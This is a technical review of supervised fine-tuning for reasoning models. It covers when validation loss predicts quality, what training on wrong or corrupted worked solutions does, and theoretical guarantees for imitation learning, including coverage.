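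Models with lower loss generally gave better responses. The rank correlation between loss and quality, which would be −1 if lower loss always meant higher quality, ranged from −0.38 to −0.88 across the four combinations of model and training method. Lower loss also went with better responses in 14 of the 16 comparisons for individual tasks. In the other two, the correlation was close to zero, and each covered only eight models with similar losses. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that developers can safely use validation loss to choose settings when the model, dataset and training method stay the same.

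The conclusion did not hold for comparisons between model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks, but their responses scored lower.

The tasks also favour validation loss because the training examples came from a process in which a model revised each response until it passed the same evaluation that later scored the fine-tuned models. A response that resembled the references was therefore likely to resemble one that had already passed. O'Neill and colleagues name this as the main caveat to their work. The correlation could be weaker with an independent test of correctness, especially where one wrong number makes an otherwise good solution wrong.

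Even on these tasks, validation loss was a poor guide for choosing the number of epochs. With 5,000 training examples, the loss in every run reached its minimum after about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while the quality scores held steady or improved. This matches the single-attempt result on GSM8K, although the models here are much newer and the tasks are of a different kind.

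But training for eight epochs also weakened general instruction following, which neither the loss nor the task score measured. On IFEval, a test of this ability, one Qwen model fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. O'Neill and colleagues therefore still recommend stopping at around two epochs. In another experiment, two eight-epoch runs ended with nearly the same validation loss, 0.13 and 0.14, but scored 0.15 and 0.39 on IFEval. The run with the lower score had kept its learning rate constant instead of reducing it over time. This was a single comparison, but it shows that models with similar losses can differ greatly in what they have forgotten.

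In a smaller experiment, Sun (2026), in *SignalReasoner*, fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for one epoch on 3,542 worked solutions, some on wireless communications and the rest on general mathematics. Validation loss fell from 1.01 to about 0.684, then rose to about 0.71 while training loss continued to fall. This rise also coincided with harm, as reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than from an earlier one. Sun believes the final model's outputs had become too narrow for it to explore alternatives, which is similar to Jin and colleagues' explanation for their late checkpoints.

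Sun does not report the size of this difference. All the published runs that combined the two stages started from the earlier checkpoint, and the best of them reached 39.1% on a benchmark of wireless problems, up from 28.8% after SFT alone.

### When loss is a usable guide

Held-out loss is most useful for comparing runs that use the same model and dataset and train for a similar number of epochs, when the test problems resemble the training problems. A badly chosen learning rate is likely to make the model worse at predicting both the wording and the tokens that determine whether a solution is correct, so a clearly higher loss is a good reason to reject a run. The loss is also easy to compute, since it doesn't require generating solutions or checking them.

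Small differences in loss are much less informative. O'Neill and colleagues switched to a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns slopes into weight updates. Validation loss was equal or at most 0.012 nats lower on all four tasks, but response quality was about the same. A sensible procedure is to use loss to discard the clearly bad runs, then measure accuracy directly for the few that remain.

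The Baseten experiments, like the DeepSeek and gpt-oss traces, show why developers should not compare losses from different datasets. The choice of dataset accounted for 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size together accounted for almost none. Loss on familiar problems also doesn't show whether a model will handle a changed rule, so developers who care about this have to test it separately.

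The right number of epochs depends on how people will use the model. If they will use its first answer, the developer should track pass@1 on held-out problems, which may keep improving long after the loss has started rising. If a checker will choose among 100 attempts, the developer should track pass@100, which may peak much earlier.

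## Does it matter whether the worked solutions are correct?

The imitation loss does not measure whether a solution is correct, so training a model on wrong solutions is a good way to find out what SFT transfers. In most published experiments on mathematics, this training makes the model more accurate than it was before, though usually less accurate than a model trained on correct solutions. If the model copied everything in its training data equally well, it would learn to give wrong answers. But some kinds of wrong data do seriously harm the model.

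### Wrong answers and random digits

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 solutions to math problems. Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had written the solutions as long traces with false starts, checks and changes of approach, and all ended in the right answer. The team then repeated the training with wrong or altered traces and tested each model on four math benchmarks.

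| Training data | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct traces, 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| Correct traces, 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct traces, all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct traces, all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct traces, all steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

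The paper's table lists the original model's average as 56.7%, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%, which also appears elsewhere in the paper.

About 4,600 traces with wrong answers thus produced nearly three quarters of the improvement that correct traces did. The 3.2-point gap comes mostly from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The model trained on wrong answers solved 9 of them, and the model trained on correct answers solved 12. On the other three benchmarks, their averages differ by one point. The problems QwQ got wrong were probably also harder than the ones it got right, and harder problems may make better training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether wrong answers do a little harm or none.

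The results with random digits look stranger. The team replaced each selected digit with a random one from 0 to 9, so after 70% randomisation a position still holds its original digit 37% of the time (30% because it was left alone and 7% because the random digit happened to match). A number such as 168 stays intact about once in twenty times. But each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7% of the time, so the right digit is more than five times as common as any other. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, as in the pen problem, where the answer is 138 nine times and 148 once, so a model that minimised the loss would still rank the right digit first.

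When every digit is random, the correct digit appears no more often than any other. Accuracy then falls to 2.7%, so SFT can teach a capable model to write nonsense. Li, Cao and colleagues do not explain the drop this way, and the explanation is incomplete because the model also has to work out each digit from earlier text with scrambled numbers. But it fits the sudden drop in accuracy between 70% and 100% random digits.

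Changing the order of the steps did more harm than most changes to their content. The team used a language model to cut each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps or swapped in steps from other correct traces. They left the written-up solution at the end of each response unchanged. After training on fully shuffled traces, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with swapped steps, it would write a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

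The claim in the paper's subtitle that structure matters and content does not is a little misleading, because the order of the steps is part of what makes an argument correct. For example, a true statement about triangles does not justify the next line of a counting problem. The experiments are better read as comparing scattered mistakes within steps with broken connections between steps. The mistakes within steps harmed the model's performance much less.

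*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) supports the result on wrong answers at a larger scale. The researchers used an automatic checker to sort long traces by correctness, then fine-tuned models separately on 22,222 right ones and 25,778 wrong ones. Models trained on the wrong traces achieved the vast majority of the improvement in mathematics that models trained on the right ones did. Correctness also made little difference on tests of general reasoning, science and coding.

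### Wrong traces from a model against right solutions from people

Wrong traces can even be better training data than correct human-written solutions. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B-IT attempt each training problem 64 times and used a checker to sort the attempts into right and wrong. For each problem that had both, they picked one of each. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the right traces, the wrong traces or the dataset's human-written solutions. The table gives each model's highest test accuracy during training.

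| Test and model | Human solutions | Wrong traces | Right traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

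The MATH result for Gemma is reliable. Across five random seeds, its accuracy averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong traces and 22.3% with right ones, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The Llama result is less reliable because it uses the best accuracy reached during training, which favours a run whose accuracy fluctuates. Llama's average accuracy on MATH was 15% with wrong traces and 17% with human solutions. Qwen already scored 53% before training and gained nothing from the wrong traces. On GSM8K, the teacher made so few mistakes that each training set had only 594 examples.

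The result is very different on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The smaller models solved none of the puzzles without examples in the prompt, and 6% to 16% with four worked examples. Training on right traces raised accuracy to 34% or more, about twice the accuracy from training on wrong traces. This is also a cleaner test of correctness than the comparison with human solutions, because the same teacher wrote both sets of traces and each set contains 7,131.

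In one Countdown puzzle, the goal is to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. A correct trace reaches (86 − 50) + 63 − 42, while a wrong one ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. Much of the skill in Countdown lies in checking an expression against the target and continuing if it fails, but a wrong trace shows the failed expression being submitted as the answer. That may be why training on wrong answers does more harm here than on GSM8K, although Chandra and colleagues say more generally that the task needs a logically precise sequence of operations.

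### Wrong steps before a right answer

In all these experiments, a wrong trace is one that ends in a wrong answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, instead put wrong steps before right answers. Their tasks involve answering questions about a passage. In one example from CoTemp QA, a test about events that overlap in time, the passage lists a man's jobs and the question is where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. A correct trace names the type of time relation and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, the researchers chose a wrong relation and an irrelevant fact but always kept the right answer.

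| Test and model | No trace | Correct trace | Incorrect trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

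Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons. In one of the other three, bAbI with Qwen, the difference is three questions out of 376. But in five of the seven, the model did better with no trace than with correct traces, so the steps often weren't much use. The models could find the answer directly in the passage, and the loss on the answer tokens always trained them toward the right answer. In this situation, a model can learn to ignore an irrelevant trace, as Bhambri and colleagues also suggest. Ignoring the steps would be much harder in a long calculation, where the answer depends on numbers that don't appear in the problem.

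However, the models learned to imitate the wrong steps along with the right answers. On CoTemp QA, Qwen named the right time relation in 47% of its traces after training on correct traces, and in 20% after training on incorrect ones. On bAbI, neither model ever quoted the right supporting fact after training on incorrect traces. A test that scores only answers would not reveal the wrong steps.

### A case where wrong answers ruined the model

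The clearest contrary result comes from *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (Kabra, Jha and Reddy, 2025), which fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on short traces that answer reading-comprehension questions, then tested it on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions include enough information to answer them. For those that don't, the model should say so instead of guessing from someone's age, religion or nationality.

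On nationality questions with enough information, the original model answered 69% correctly. Training on right traces raised this to 94%, training on a mixture of right and wrong traces raised it to 82%, and training on wrong traces alone lowered it to 15%. On questions without enough information, the original model scored 15%, and the three trained models scored 80%, 57% and 14% respectively. The results for age and religion follow the same order. The mixture contained all the right traces plus the wrong ones, so adding wrong traces lowered accuracy even though it made the training set larger.

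Kabra and colleagues conclude that flawed reasoning introduces biases instead of just adding noise. Their experiment can't separate the effect of flawed reasoning from that of a flawed final answer, because the wrong traces had both. But it shows that the tolerance for errors seen in mathematics does not extend to every task. These traces are short, averaging 140 tokens when the answer is right and 244 when it is wrong, so a wrong answer makes up more of the text than in a trace of several thousand tokens. The errors may also have been more uniform. A habit such as answering when the passage lacks the information appears in the same form in many examples, so averaging over them does not remove it the way it removes random digits.

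### Valid steps and familiar wording

Why would a wrong solution to a math problem help at all? Chandra and colleagues propose two reasons, and their experiments test both.

The first is that most of a wrong solution is usually right. In one GSM8K problem, 24 kilos of sugar are divided equally into four bags, and one bag tears and loses half its contents. The wrong trace correctly finds 6 kilos per bag, 3 kilos lost and 3 kilos left in the torn bag. It then counts 3 kilos instead of 6 for each of the other three bags and answers 12 instead of 21. SFT on this trace reinforces three good steps and one bad one. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong MATH traces from each of two teachers and found only minor problems in six of one teacher's traces and seven of the other's. The samples are tiny, but another experiment supports the idea.

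For this experiment, the team asked the teacher to write solutions in which every step was wrong. One problem was to find how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26 instead of 3. Gemma-2-2B scored 23% on MATH after training on correct solutions. Its score fell to 18% when a quarter of the solutions were flawed, 14% when half were, 12% when three quarters were and 8% when all were. Before training, the model scored 12% without examples in the prompt, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse.

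The second reason is that text by a related model resembles what the smaller model would write, which makes it easier to learn from. The loss at the start of training, which measures this resemblance, was 0.86 for Gemma-2-2B on the human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 on all the synthetic sets. To test the idea, the team had the 27-billion-parameter teacher rewrite the human solutions in its own words while keeping the logic. The rewritten solutions raised MATH accuracy from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter version. In the printed example, the rewriting also adds a standard line for the final answer, so some of the gain may come from clearer formatting.

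Familiar wording can explain why training on wrong traces sometimes works better than training on human solutions, but it doesn't explain the difference in results between right and wrong traces from the same teacher. The starting loss was 0.57 for the right traces, 0.58 for the ordinary wrong ones and 0.59 for the thoroughly flawed ones, so the wording was about equally familiar in all three cases. Accuracy after training was 23%, 19% and 8% respectively, so the model did better when more of the mathematics was right.

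### Skills the model already had

A third explanation is that SFT mostly elicits skills instead of teaching them. On this view, the model learned the mathematics in earlier training but rarely uses it well when asked for a solution. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to follow habits that bring the skill out, such as writing at length and checking its results. A wrong trace can demonstrate these habits as well as a right one.

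Li, Cao and colleagues' results fit this view. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used an average of 684 tokens per problem on a 500-problem MATH test before training, and 3,972 after training on correct traces. Training on published short solutions, by contrast, lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 3 to 14 points. Training on long traces also produced similar gains when the team updated fewer than 5% of the parameters, which suggests that the model had little new knowledge to store.

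They also compared fine-tuning with repeated sampling. On OlympiadBench, a fine-tuned model with one attempt per problem did about as well as the original model did when an answer key picked the best of its 2 to 16 attempts. Fine-tuning had turned part of the original pass@16 into pass@1. Models that rarely found a right answer gained little. Llama-3.1-8B scored below 10% even with eight attempts, and training on correct long traces improved it only marginally. These results suggest that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already sometimes find, rather than teaching it new skills, but weak models might also gain little because the traces are too difficult for them to learn from.

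The small models in *Shape of Thought* provide similar evidence. With four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B solved 17% of the MATH problems and Llama-3.1-8B solved 19%. Their best scores after fine-tuning on the full set of 7,500 correct human solutions were the same.

If elicitation fully explained the results, correctness should matter little where the model already has the skill and much more where it doesn't. Countdown fits the second half of this prediction, but BBQ contradicts the first. Llama 3.1 8B could already answer most of the BBQ questions that came with enough information, yet training on wrong traces lowered its accuracy on them to 15%. Fine-tuning can make bad ways of answering more likely as well as good ones, so an existing skill does not protect a model from consistently bad data.

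### Correctness as a property of training data

A checker that compares final answers gives a single label to a whole trace, which may be several thousand tokens long. A trace that goes wrong only in its last calculation gets the same label as one that uses invented formulas throughout, even though the first shares far more text with a correct solution. A trace can also reach the right answer through invalid steps. The label is therefore a crude measure of how much correct reasoning a trace contains, which helps explain why it often predicts the trace's value for training only weakly.

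This finding is about the label, and it doesn't make correctness irrelevant. All the experiments score the trained model on whether its answers are right, and training on thoroughly wrong mathematics or random digits lowers that score. When one teacher wrote both sets of traces, correct traces did better in Li, Cao and colleagues' comparison, for Gemma-2-2B on MATH, for all three models on Countdown, and on BBQ, where the margin was wide. Where wrong traces did better in *Shape of Thought*, the difference was one or two points.

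Removing wrong traces can still lower a model's accuracy, because the filter also changes which problems remain. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, had a reasoning model write traces for 1,000 hard problems and shortened those that contained more reasoning than a companion model needed. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on the AIME 2025 competition and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, while training on only the 421 with right answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and the filter had disproportionately removed long traces on difficult problems, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the wrong answers themselves were harmless.

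The numbers are also not very reliable. Each competition has 30 problems, so the differences are two and six problems. In the main results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which average 16 attempts per problem, the full method scored only 32.7% on HMMT 2025. The original model in the filtering experiment scored 73.3% on AIME 2025, higher than any of the fine-tuned versions.

A developer with plenty of correct traces on hard problems has little reason to keep the wrong ones. If most traces on the hard problems are wrong, it makes sense to train with and without the wrong traces and compare accuracy. Developers can also filter traces by their steps, not only their final answers. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, selecting examples whose steps are relevant and follow coherently from one another can improve results further. This is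 consistent with Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, where shuffling the steps hurt results even though every trace would have passed a check of its final answer.

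## When does imitating correct text guarantee correct answers?

If the demonstrator, the person or model that wrote the worked solutions, is always right, a model that copies it perfectly will also always be right. Suppose the demonstrator solves the pen problem one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, and both solutions end in 138. A model with the same probabilities also ends in 138 every time, even though its answers were never checked during training. The average imitation loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the demonstrator's, so SFT pushes the model to copy the demonstrator, including any mistakes.

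No fine-tuned model is a perfect copy, so this argument is useful only if a nearly perfect copy is nearly as accurate.

### How close the copy has to be

Even a perfect copy has some loss, because the demonstrator's wording varies. If the demonstrator writes "make" half the time and "hold" the other half, no model can average less than 0.69 nats on that token. The distance from a perfect copy is the loss above this minimum. Added up over a whole solution and averaged over the solutions the demonstrator writes, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

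KL = average of log( p_demonstrator(y | x) / p_model(y | x) )

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, turns this into a statement about accuracy:

demonstrator's accuracy − model's accuracy ≤ √(KL / 2)

The inequality holds for any definition of a right answer, because it limits how much the two distributions can differ in the probability they assign to any set of texts. But the KL here is summed over the whole solution, so a small excess per token becomes large in a long solution. The table shows the effect for solutions of 1,000 tokens.

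| Excess loss per token (nats) | KL for the whole solution | Largest accuracy gap the inequality allows | Lowest possible accuracy if the demonstrator is always right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00002 | 0.02 | 10 points | 98% |
| 0.0002 | 0.2 | 32 points | 82% |
| 0.002 | 2 | 100 points | 14% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 100 points | 0.0000002% |

At 0.002 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing. The last column uses a sharper bound that holds only if the demonstrator is always correct. Grouping all texts into "right" and "wrong" cannot increase the KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model. The demonstrator then has all its probability on "right", so the divergence between the grouped distributions is −log of the model's accuracy. The accuracy is therefore at least e^(−KL), where KL is the divergence over whole texts. This bound helps a lot when the model is very close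 to the demonstrator, but at 0.02 nats per token it is useless too.

These are worst cases, in which all the excess loss falls on tokens that decide the answer. In practice, much of it may fall on tokens that affect only wording, and the model may be far more accurate than the guarantee implies. But developers usually can't measure the excess. The fine-tuned models described earlier had average losses of 0.2 to 0.6 nats per token on long reasoning traces, and nobody knows how much of that came from variation in the demonstrator's own solutions. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that KL depends on the demonstrator's probabilities, which are generally unknown. They are available in distillation, where the demonstrator is another model whose probabilities the developer can read.

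### Errors that build on errors

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how errors can compound with length when a program learns a sequence of actions by copying an expert. Suppose the program chooses a bad action with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the T chances to make a first mistake. The other arises because a mistake can lead to a situation that never occurred in training, where the program may go wrong at every remaining step. With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.0001, the program would take 0.1 bad steps on average if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, but the bound allows 100.

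A model that writes 158 instead of 168 is in a similar position for the rest of the solution. One response is to train the model on text it has written itself.

For worked solutions, the squared term overstates the harm, because a checker marks the whole solution right or wrong. A solution with 400 bad tokens after the first mistake is no more wrong than a solution with one. The chance of making any mistake is at most Tε, or 10% in the example, so accuracy falls by at most 10 points. This bound still grows with length, and at 10,000 tokens it no longer guarantees any accuracy.

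Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation with the logarithmic loss can avoid even this growth. Behavior cloning is the robotics term for plain imitation of recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given and asked how much damage it could do. But the logarithmic losses on the tokens add up to the logarithmic loss on the whole solution, so a model that minimises this sum on enough examples learns a distribution over whole solutions close to the demonstrator's. If the total reward for a solution is bounded whatever its length, as with a right-or-wrong verdict, the number of examples needed does not have to depend on the length.

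Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give a version of this result for question answering. Suppose the demonstrator is one of |Π| known candidates, and training picks the candidate with the lowest loss on m examples. If the demonstrator is always right, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error ≤ 6 log(2|Π| / δ) / m

If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the model's accuracy falls below the demonstrator's by at most the square root of the same expression. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the shortfall is under one percentage point for a demonstrator who never errs and under ten for one who sometimes does. The number of tokens doesn't appear in the formula.

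Solution length can still matter indirectly if longer solutions require a more complicated model, because that increases the number of candidates. The demonstrator also has to be one of the candidates. If we count every setting of a neural network's weights as a candidate, then for a network with a billion 32-bit weights, the formula requires more than 100 billion examples before it guarantees anything. Real networks need far fewer, so the formula explains why length is not an obstacle in principle, but it can't predict the accuracy of an actual training run.

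### Simple demonstrators and simple rules

Joshi and colleagues question whether the demonstrator is the right thing to model. A user needs only one of the many right solutions to a problem, but a guarantee based on copying has to assume that the demonstrator's habits, such as how particular students choose among the solutions they could write, are simple enough to learn. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for correctness is simple, in that it belongs to a known list R of candidate rules, each specifying the right answers to every question. The demonstrator may choose among the right answers in any way.

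When the demonstrator is always right, this assumption about rules is weaker than the corresponding one about demonstrators. We can turn any list of candidate demonstrators into a list of rules of the same length or shorter, by giving each demonstrator a rule that accepts the answers it might give. The reverse doesn't work, because a single rule that accepts several answers is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators.

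A model can answer every question correctly even when it cannot learn to imitate the demonstrator. Suppose every question has two possible answers and both are right. The model then needs no training to be right every time. But if the demonstrator picks between the two answers arbitrarily for each question, no number of examples will reveal its choice on a new question.

Joshi and colleagues then construct two cases in which minimising the imitation loss (maximum likelihood) fails even though the demonstrator is always right. In the first, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. One candidate rule accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. The first rule is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0. Training chooses among all models that give only answers accepted by one of the rules. Any model that answers 0 to every training question has the lowest possible loss, even if it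 answers 1 to every other question. If the training set covers only 1% of the questions that users ask, a model that does this is right 1% of the time.

This statement is only about what the loss allows. In practice, a network trained only on zeros would almost certainly keep answering 0, but that would be due to how networks generalise, since the loss is the same for both models.

Allowing fewer models can fail to fix the problem, as the second construction shows. It has one question with 20 possible answers. Rule 1 accepts answer S and nine others. Rule 2, the true rule, accepts S and the remaining ten. The demonstrator always gives S. The developer allows only one model for each rule, and each model spreads its probability evenly over the answers its rule accepts.

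| Model | Probability of S | Loss per example | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Based on rule 1 | 1/10 | 2.30 nats | 10% |
| Based on rule 2 | 1/11 | 2.40 nats | 100% |

Maximum likelihood picks the model based on rule 1, however many examples there are. With longer lists of answers, its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero. The failure depends on the restriction, since an unrestricted model would give S a probability of one and always be right. The theorems prove that a simple rule and flawless demonstrations are not enough to make the imitation loss safe. They don't establish how often real fine-tuning fails this way, because language models are far more flexible than the two models in this table and far less arbitrary than those in the first construction.

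### A learner that does not copy

Joshi and colleagues also describe a method that succeeds under the assumption about rules. It gives each candidate rule a weight, starting at 1. For every training question, it answers before it sees the demonstration, choosing the answer with the largest total weight among the rules that accept it. It never finds out whether its own answer was right. It only sees the demonstrator's answer and then updates the weights:

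- A rule that rejects the demonstration drops to zero.
- A rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer doubles.
- A rule that accepts both keeps its weight.

For example, suppose the pen problem has four candidate rules. All of them require the right number, but they differ on how to present it, and the true rule is that an answer needs its unit. At the start, "138" and "138 pens" each satisfy two of the rules. The learner breaks the tie by answering "138", which is wrong, and then sees the demonstration "138 pens".

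| Candidate rule | Old weight | Accepts "138" | Accepts "138 pens" | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the bare number is right | 1 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Only the number with its unit is right | 1 | No | Yes | 2 |
| Either is right | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Only a full sentence is right | 1 | No | No | 0 |

On the next question, a number with its unit has a total weight of 3 and a bare number has 1, so the learner includes the unit and is right from then on. It still hasn't determined whether bare numbers are acceptable, but it doesn't need to, because both surviving rules accept a number with its unit.

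The doubling limits the number of mistakes. Each time the learner is wrong, the true rule rejects the learner's answer and accepts the demonstration, so its weight doubles. The total weight of all rules never rises. Because the learner chose the answer with the most support, the rules that accept only the demonstration weigh no more than the rules that accept only the learner's answer. The first group doubles and the second drops to zero, so the weight gained can't exceed the weight lost. After M mistakes, the true rule's weight is 2 to the power of M, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|. With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes. A plain majority vote among the rules not yet ruled out is guaranteed only to make at most 999 mistakes, and for some lists of 1,000 rules it makes at least 499.

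To answer new questions after training, the method uses the weights from a random point in its pass through the m examples. Its error rate is then at most a constant times log|R| / m, plus a term for the desired confidence. For 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is about two percentage points. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, a softer update lowers the weights without setting them to zero. The model is then guaranteed to be nearly as accurate as the demonstrator, but the gap between them shrinks more slowly as m grows.

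Nobody can run this method on a language model as it stands. It stores a weight for every rule, and if the rules are the possible settings of a neural network, their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters of 32 bits each give about 10⁹⁶ rules. The method also has to search all possible answers for the one with the most support. Joshi and colleagues leave open which rules to use in practice and whether a computationally feasible approximation would beat ordinary SFT. For math problems with known numerical answers, the developer already has the rule and can check the model's attempts directly. The approach is more interesting for tasks where experts can write good answers but nobody has written down what makes them good.

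### Several answers to each question

In the example with 20 answers, the model chosen by maximum likelihood is right only 10% of the time, but 22 independent attempts have about a 90% chance of including the right answer. A model trained by imitation can therefore be useful for repeated sampling even when its first answer is usually wrong.

In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) study how much easier learning becomes when the model may return k answers and only the best one counts. They still assume a known list of rules but let the demonstrator be arbitrarily bad. To come within ε of the demonstrator's accuracy, a model that returns one answer can need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², whereas a number proportional to 1/ε is enough for a model that returns two or more.

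Their explanation uses one question with two possible answers, a and b. One is right, and the demonstrator gives it, say, 52% of the time. To match the demonstrator's accuracy with a single answer, the model has to learn which answer is more frequent, and telling 52% from 48% takes thousands of examples. A model that returns both answers always includes the right one and needs no examples. It has to return both deliberately, because two independent samples from a copy of the demonstrator would include the right answer only 77% of the time.

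Allowing still more answers gives a further, smaller gain. With k answers, the part of the required number of examples that depends on the list of rules shrinks in proportion to 1/log k, so going from 2 answers to 32 divides it by five. Joshi and colleagues had already found a similar improvement for demonstrators who are always right, and Chakraborty and Ma extended it to imperfect ones. The improvement can disappear if a single model has to do well under every rule on the list at once.

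The comparison favours the model, because it uses the best of the model's k answers but only one answer from the demonstrator. The result also assumes an idealised learner that keeps weights over rules, like Joshi and colleagues' learner. A model trained with ordinary SFT instead samples its answers independently, and how well this works depends on how much probability training has given to good responses.

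### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues call this property coverage, and their theory is the best available defence of training by next-token prediction. They measure how much of the demonstrator's output a model fails to cover. For a number of attempts N, the coverage profile is

Cov(N) = probability that p_demonstrator(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N

where x is a random problem and y a solution drawn from the demonstrator. A solution counts as uncovered if the model gives it no more than 1/N of the probability that the demonstrator does. Lower values are therefore better.

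In the pen problem, suppose the demonstrator writes the reference solution with probability 0.9 and the short solution "12 × 14 = 168, minus 30 leaves 138" with probability 0.1. A model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.0001. The ratios of the demonstrator's probabilities to the model's are 3 and 1,000, so with N = 10 the model fails to cover 10% of the demonstrator's output. The KL divergence is 1.7 nats. If the model's probability for the short solution fell to one in a billion, KL would rise to 2.8, and if it fell to zero, KL would be infinite, but Cov(10) would stay at 10%. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so one solution that is very unlikely under the model can dominate it, while the coverage profile counts only how often the ratio is too large.

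This quantity governs how well best-of-N works, where we sample N solutions and keep one that passes a checker. Suppose the demonstrator is always right and the model covers everything the demonstrator writes on a problem, meaning it gives each of those solutions more than 1/N of the demonstrator's probability. The model's total probability of a right solution is then also more than 1/N, so N attempts have at least a 63% chance of producing one, and 3N attempts at least a 95% chance. On problems where the model covers none of the demonstrator's solutions, every attempt may fail. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that with a number of attempts proportional to N, the shortfall in accuracy is of the same order as Cov(N), and that no better general guarantee is possible.

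The definition compares whole texts, so a model that always reaches 138 in its own words could count as covering none of the demonstrator's solutions. Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a version that compares only the probabilities of final answers. So although good coverage is enough for repeated sampling to work, a model with poor coverage of one demonstrator's texts may still do well.

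### Why coverage can improve while the loss stays large

A low KL divergence implies good coverage, but the standard inequality is too weak to explain why repeated sampling works:

Cov(N) ≤ KL / (log N − 1)

For a KL of 2 nats, or 0.002 nats per token in a 1,000-token solution, this inequality guarantees an uncovered share of 10% or less only after more than a billion attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues also show that KL can grow in proportion to solution length, even for a family of models with a single adjustable parameter.

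They therefore analyse coverage directly, and their main theorem limits the uncovered share without any explicit dependence on length. The proof relies on the same unbounded logarithm that lets a confident model have a high loss. With N = 1,000, every uncovered solution in the training set adds at least 6.9 nats more to the model's loss than to the demonstrator's. If the model fails to cover 500 of 10,000 training solutions, its loss on those 500 is at least 3,450 nats higher than the demonstrator's. The theorem assumes that the model could learn the demonstrator's exact probabilities, so the model with the lowest training loss must have a total loss no higher than the demonstrator's. It would have to make up the 3,450 nats by giving the other 9,500 solutions more probability than the demonstrator does. It can do this only by fitting accidents of the sample, which a family of models of limited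 complexity can do only to a limited extent. A larger N increases the extra loss from each uncovered solution, so the guarantee improves as the number of attempts grows.

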